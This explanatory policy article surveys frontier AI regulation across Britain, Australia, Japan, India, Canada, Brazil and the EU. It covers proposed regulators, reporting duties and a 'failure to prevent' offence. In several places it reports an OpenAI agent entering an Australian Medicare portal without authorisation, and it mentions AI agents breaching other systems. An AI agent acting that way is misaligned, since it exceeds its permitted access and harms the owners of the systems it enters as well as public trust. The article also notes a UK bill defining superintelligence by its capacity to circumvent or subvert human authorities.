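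The committee called for a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator that could pause risky training, block a release or suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the ministers' decision.

Keeping the regulator separate from the institute follows earlier advice. A 2024 Tony Blair Institute report, described in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*, recommended that the government keep its testers as a scientific body. The report also opposed creating any new cross-cutting AI regulator, so it does not necessarily support the committee's plan. Still, the separation makes sense because engineers may speak more freely to researchers who cannot punish their company, provided that somebody else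 can act on what the researchers find.

Narayan has said that ministers will consider regulation if voluntary arrangements stop protecting the public. But the government may not learn that those arrangements have failed until a developer withholds a model or an incident becomes public.

Labour MP Alex Sobel also introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" or otherwise defeat human authorities. This definition avoids the American bill's problem of deciding which humans an AI has to outperform, but an official would still have to judge in advance whether a system could defeat the authorities. The government does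 not support the bill, and backbenchers' bills of this kind rarely become law. Ministers have also rejected a kill switch.

### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia's existing AI safety standard is voluntary. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory national standards on July 15, before anyone in the government knew that an OpenAI agent had entered a Medicare statistics portal. Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia's AI Future* describes the July plan as covering everything from copyright to data centers' electricity use. The breach made safety a much higher priority.

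On November 10 the government said it would legislate six duties for frontier companies, which Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out. They would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
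- maintain and publish safety frameworks
- adapt as the rules and standards change

Most of this resembles California's law, but the compulsory evaluations go further. A new regulator would enforce the duties, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations.

The government has not yet published a bill or said which models would count as frontier, how fast "rapidly" is, how large the penalties would be or when the duties would start. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* forecasts more detail by the end of 2026 and a bill in Parliament in 2027.

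Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* dates the breach to June 18, but OpenAI says it learned of it only in August. A reporting deadline alone would therefore not have produced an early warning. The duty to maintain security controls could help more if the regulator interprets it as requiring developers to monitor what their agents do.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian Parliament in October that they would welcome a reporting law, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. They acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone.

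A proposed crime is likely to be more contentious. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from a government review of the breach, including one to consider reforming the criminal law. The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offense, which a company would commit if a model it had developed did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove that any employee meant to break into a computer, which would be difficult when an agent acts on its own. The Australian Federal Police has not investigated OpenAI, saying that it never received a formal report of a crime, and it is unclear whether the breach broke any existing law.

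The threat of prosecution could discourage the early reports that the government wants. A parliamentary committee tried to resolve this in its final report, which Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) covers. Under its proposal, regulators could not base penalties on what a company was required to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorized activity, but they could still investigate independently. For example, if a developer reported that its agent had entered a government website, officials could not fine it based on the report, but they could build a case from the website's own logs. This is a good compromise, because a company would gain nothing by hiding an incident that its victim had also recorded. The November announcement did not mention such protection, although the government has agreed to explore it.

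It is also unclear whether Australia has the people to do the testing. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked about the evaluators, "Where are those people in the plan?" The institute's budget is A$29.4 million over four years, or about A$7 million a year. ADM+S, an Australian research center on automated decision-making, contrasts this with roughly A$460 million for Britain's institute in the 2025 spending review. The parliamentary committee recommended more money. It also wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" inside the labs, which would take more staff than testing a finished model from outside.

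Copyright is the longest-running dispute. The government has refused to let developers train on Australian work without permission and wants them to negotiate licenses. Developers see the current rules as a barrier to training in Australia. The government would like them to train there because it thinks this would give officials more influence over the companies. The plans could also anger the Trump administration, which has called other Australian technology rules censorship. Henry Fraser, a law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, said in TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) that if the government expects a backlash, it has decided that public concern about AI matters more.

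### Japan, India, Canada and Brazil

Japan's AI Promotion Act took full effect in September 2025. Under the act, the government asks companies to cooperate with its policy, and officials can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then give advice. The act sets no compute threshold and no fines. In practice, officials rely on public requests, as when they asked OpenAI in October 2025 to stop its Sora 2 video tool from copying anime characters. Companies that care about their reputation in Japan have a reason to heed these requests, but the requests give little protection against companies that don't. The main dispute is whether this approach is enough for more serious dangers.

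India published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They list loss of control among the risks of AI but recommend relying on existing laws and voluntary measures for now. They also propose a national database of AI incidents and give the country's AI Safety Institute a role in testing. Since February 2026, India's internet rules have required labels on realistic AI-generated material, so frontier developers have firmer duties there over synthetic content than over dangerous model capabilities, such as the ability to attack a power grid. The guidelines leave open how far AI developers can use the legal protection that internet platforms have for what their users post.

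Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have regulated "high-impact" systems, with fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide revenue for the worst offenses. It lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Critics had objected that it left too many basic definitions to later regulations, and Evan Solomon, who became AI minister that May, said he would not simply bring it back. Canada has since proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Prime Minister Mark Carney once chaired. That board monitors the world's banks and recommends rules but cannot force countries to adopt them.

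Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 is the most demanding of these four. The version that the Senate passed in December 2024 sorts AI systems by risk and adds duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, much as the EU does. Fines could reach R$50 million (about $9 million) per violation, and officials could also suspend a system. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, and the Senate must agree to any changes made there. The most disputed provision would require developers to pay artists, writers and publishers whose work they use for training. Technology companies say this would drive AI development out of Brazil, and the dispute could delay the whole bill, including its safety rules.

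### One model, many regulators

A developer can reuse much of its safety work across countries. CSIS finds that American state bills, the EU's code and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments share the same four duties, which are to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments at an international summit in May 2024, before most of the laws existed, which helps explain why the laws look alike.

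Countries that impose similar duties do not necessarily accept each other's paperwork. A report to California does not count as a report to the EU's AI Office, and British testing does not exempt a model from South Korea's risk-management duties. Australia's parliamentary committee made the clearest proposal to change this. It suggested that labs training abroad could meet its evaluation requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. A lab could then have one institute test a model in depth, and Australia could rely on the results.

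GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* reports that Australia's institute has already begun testing frontier systems and works with the network. The Australian Minister for Industry and Innovation's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security* announced the institute's agreement with its British counterpart. With A$7 million a year, Australia would gain much more from reading a good British evaluation than from repeating it. But Britain's institute tests only what companies choose to give it, so a compulsory Australian duty would depend on companies volunteering their models to Britain. The plan would work better if the developer had to provide the model to whichever institute did the testing.

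Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so these governments also have to regulate foreign companies. South Korea does this by requiring a local representative. Australia plans to apply its standards to every frontier company that wants to operate there, so its strongest threat is to exclude a company from its market. That threat is limited, because Australian hospitals, banks and government departments would also lose access to the company's model. It also does little about open-weight models, which Australians can download from a developer with no office, customers or revenue in the country.

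### Europe's hopes for a global agreement

The EU is again seeking a worldwide pact. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes, European officials hope that the midterm elections, which weakened President Trump, have made an agreement more likely. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen sees cooperation with Congress as an opening for talks on worldwide rules but does not expect quick results. Henna Virkkunen is raising the subject through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and argues that incidents like the Hugging Face breach often cross borders and will probably happen again.

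Britain's parliamentary committee wants an international convention, and European safety groups asked the EU in a November letter to back Canada's board. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for a US-led global framework for testing frontier models, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation*.

The midterms help the Europeans less than they might hope. Presidents negotiate treaties, and Trump remains in office until January 2029. A treaty also needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote, but Democrats will have 56 seats.

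Congress could still make American law easier to combine with other countries' rules, for instance by letting CAISI share test results with foreign institutes or by requiring developers to warn a foreign government when their AI agents enter its systems. Either step would require a bill that Trump signed or that Congress passed over his veto, but not a treaty.
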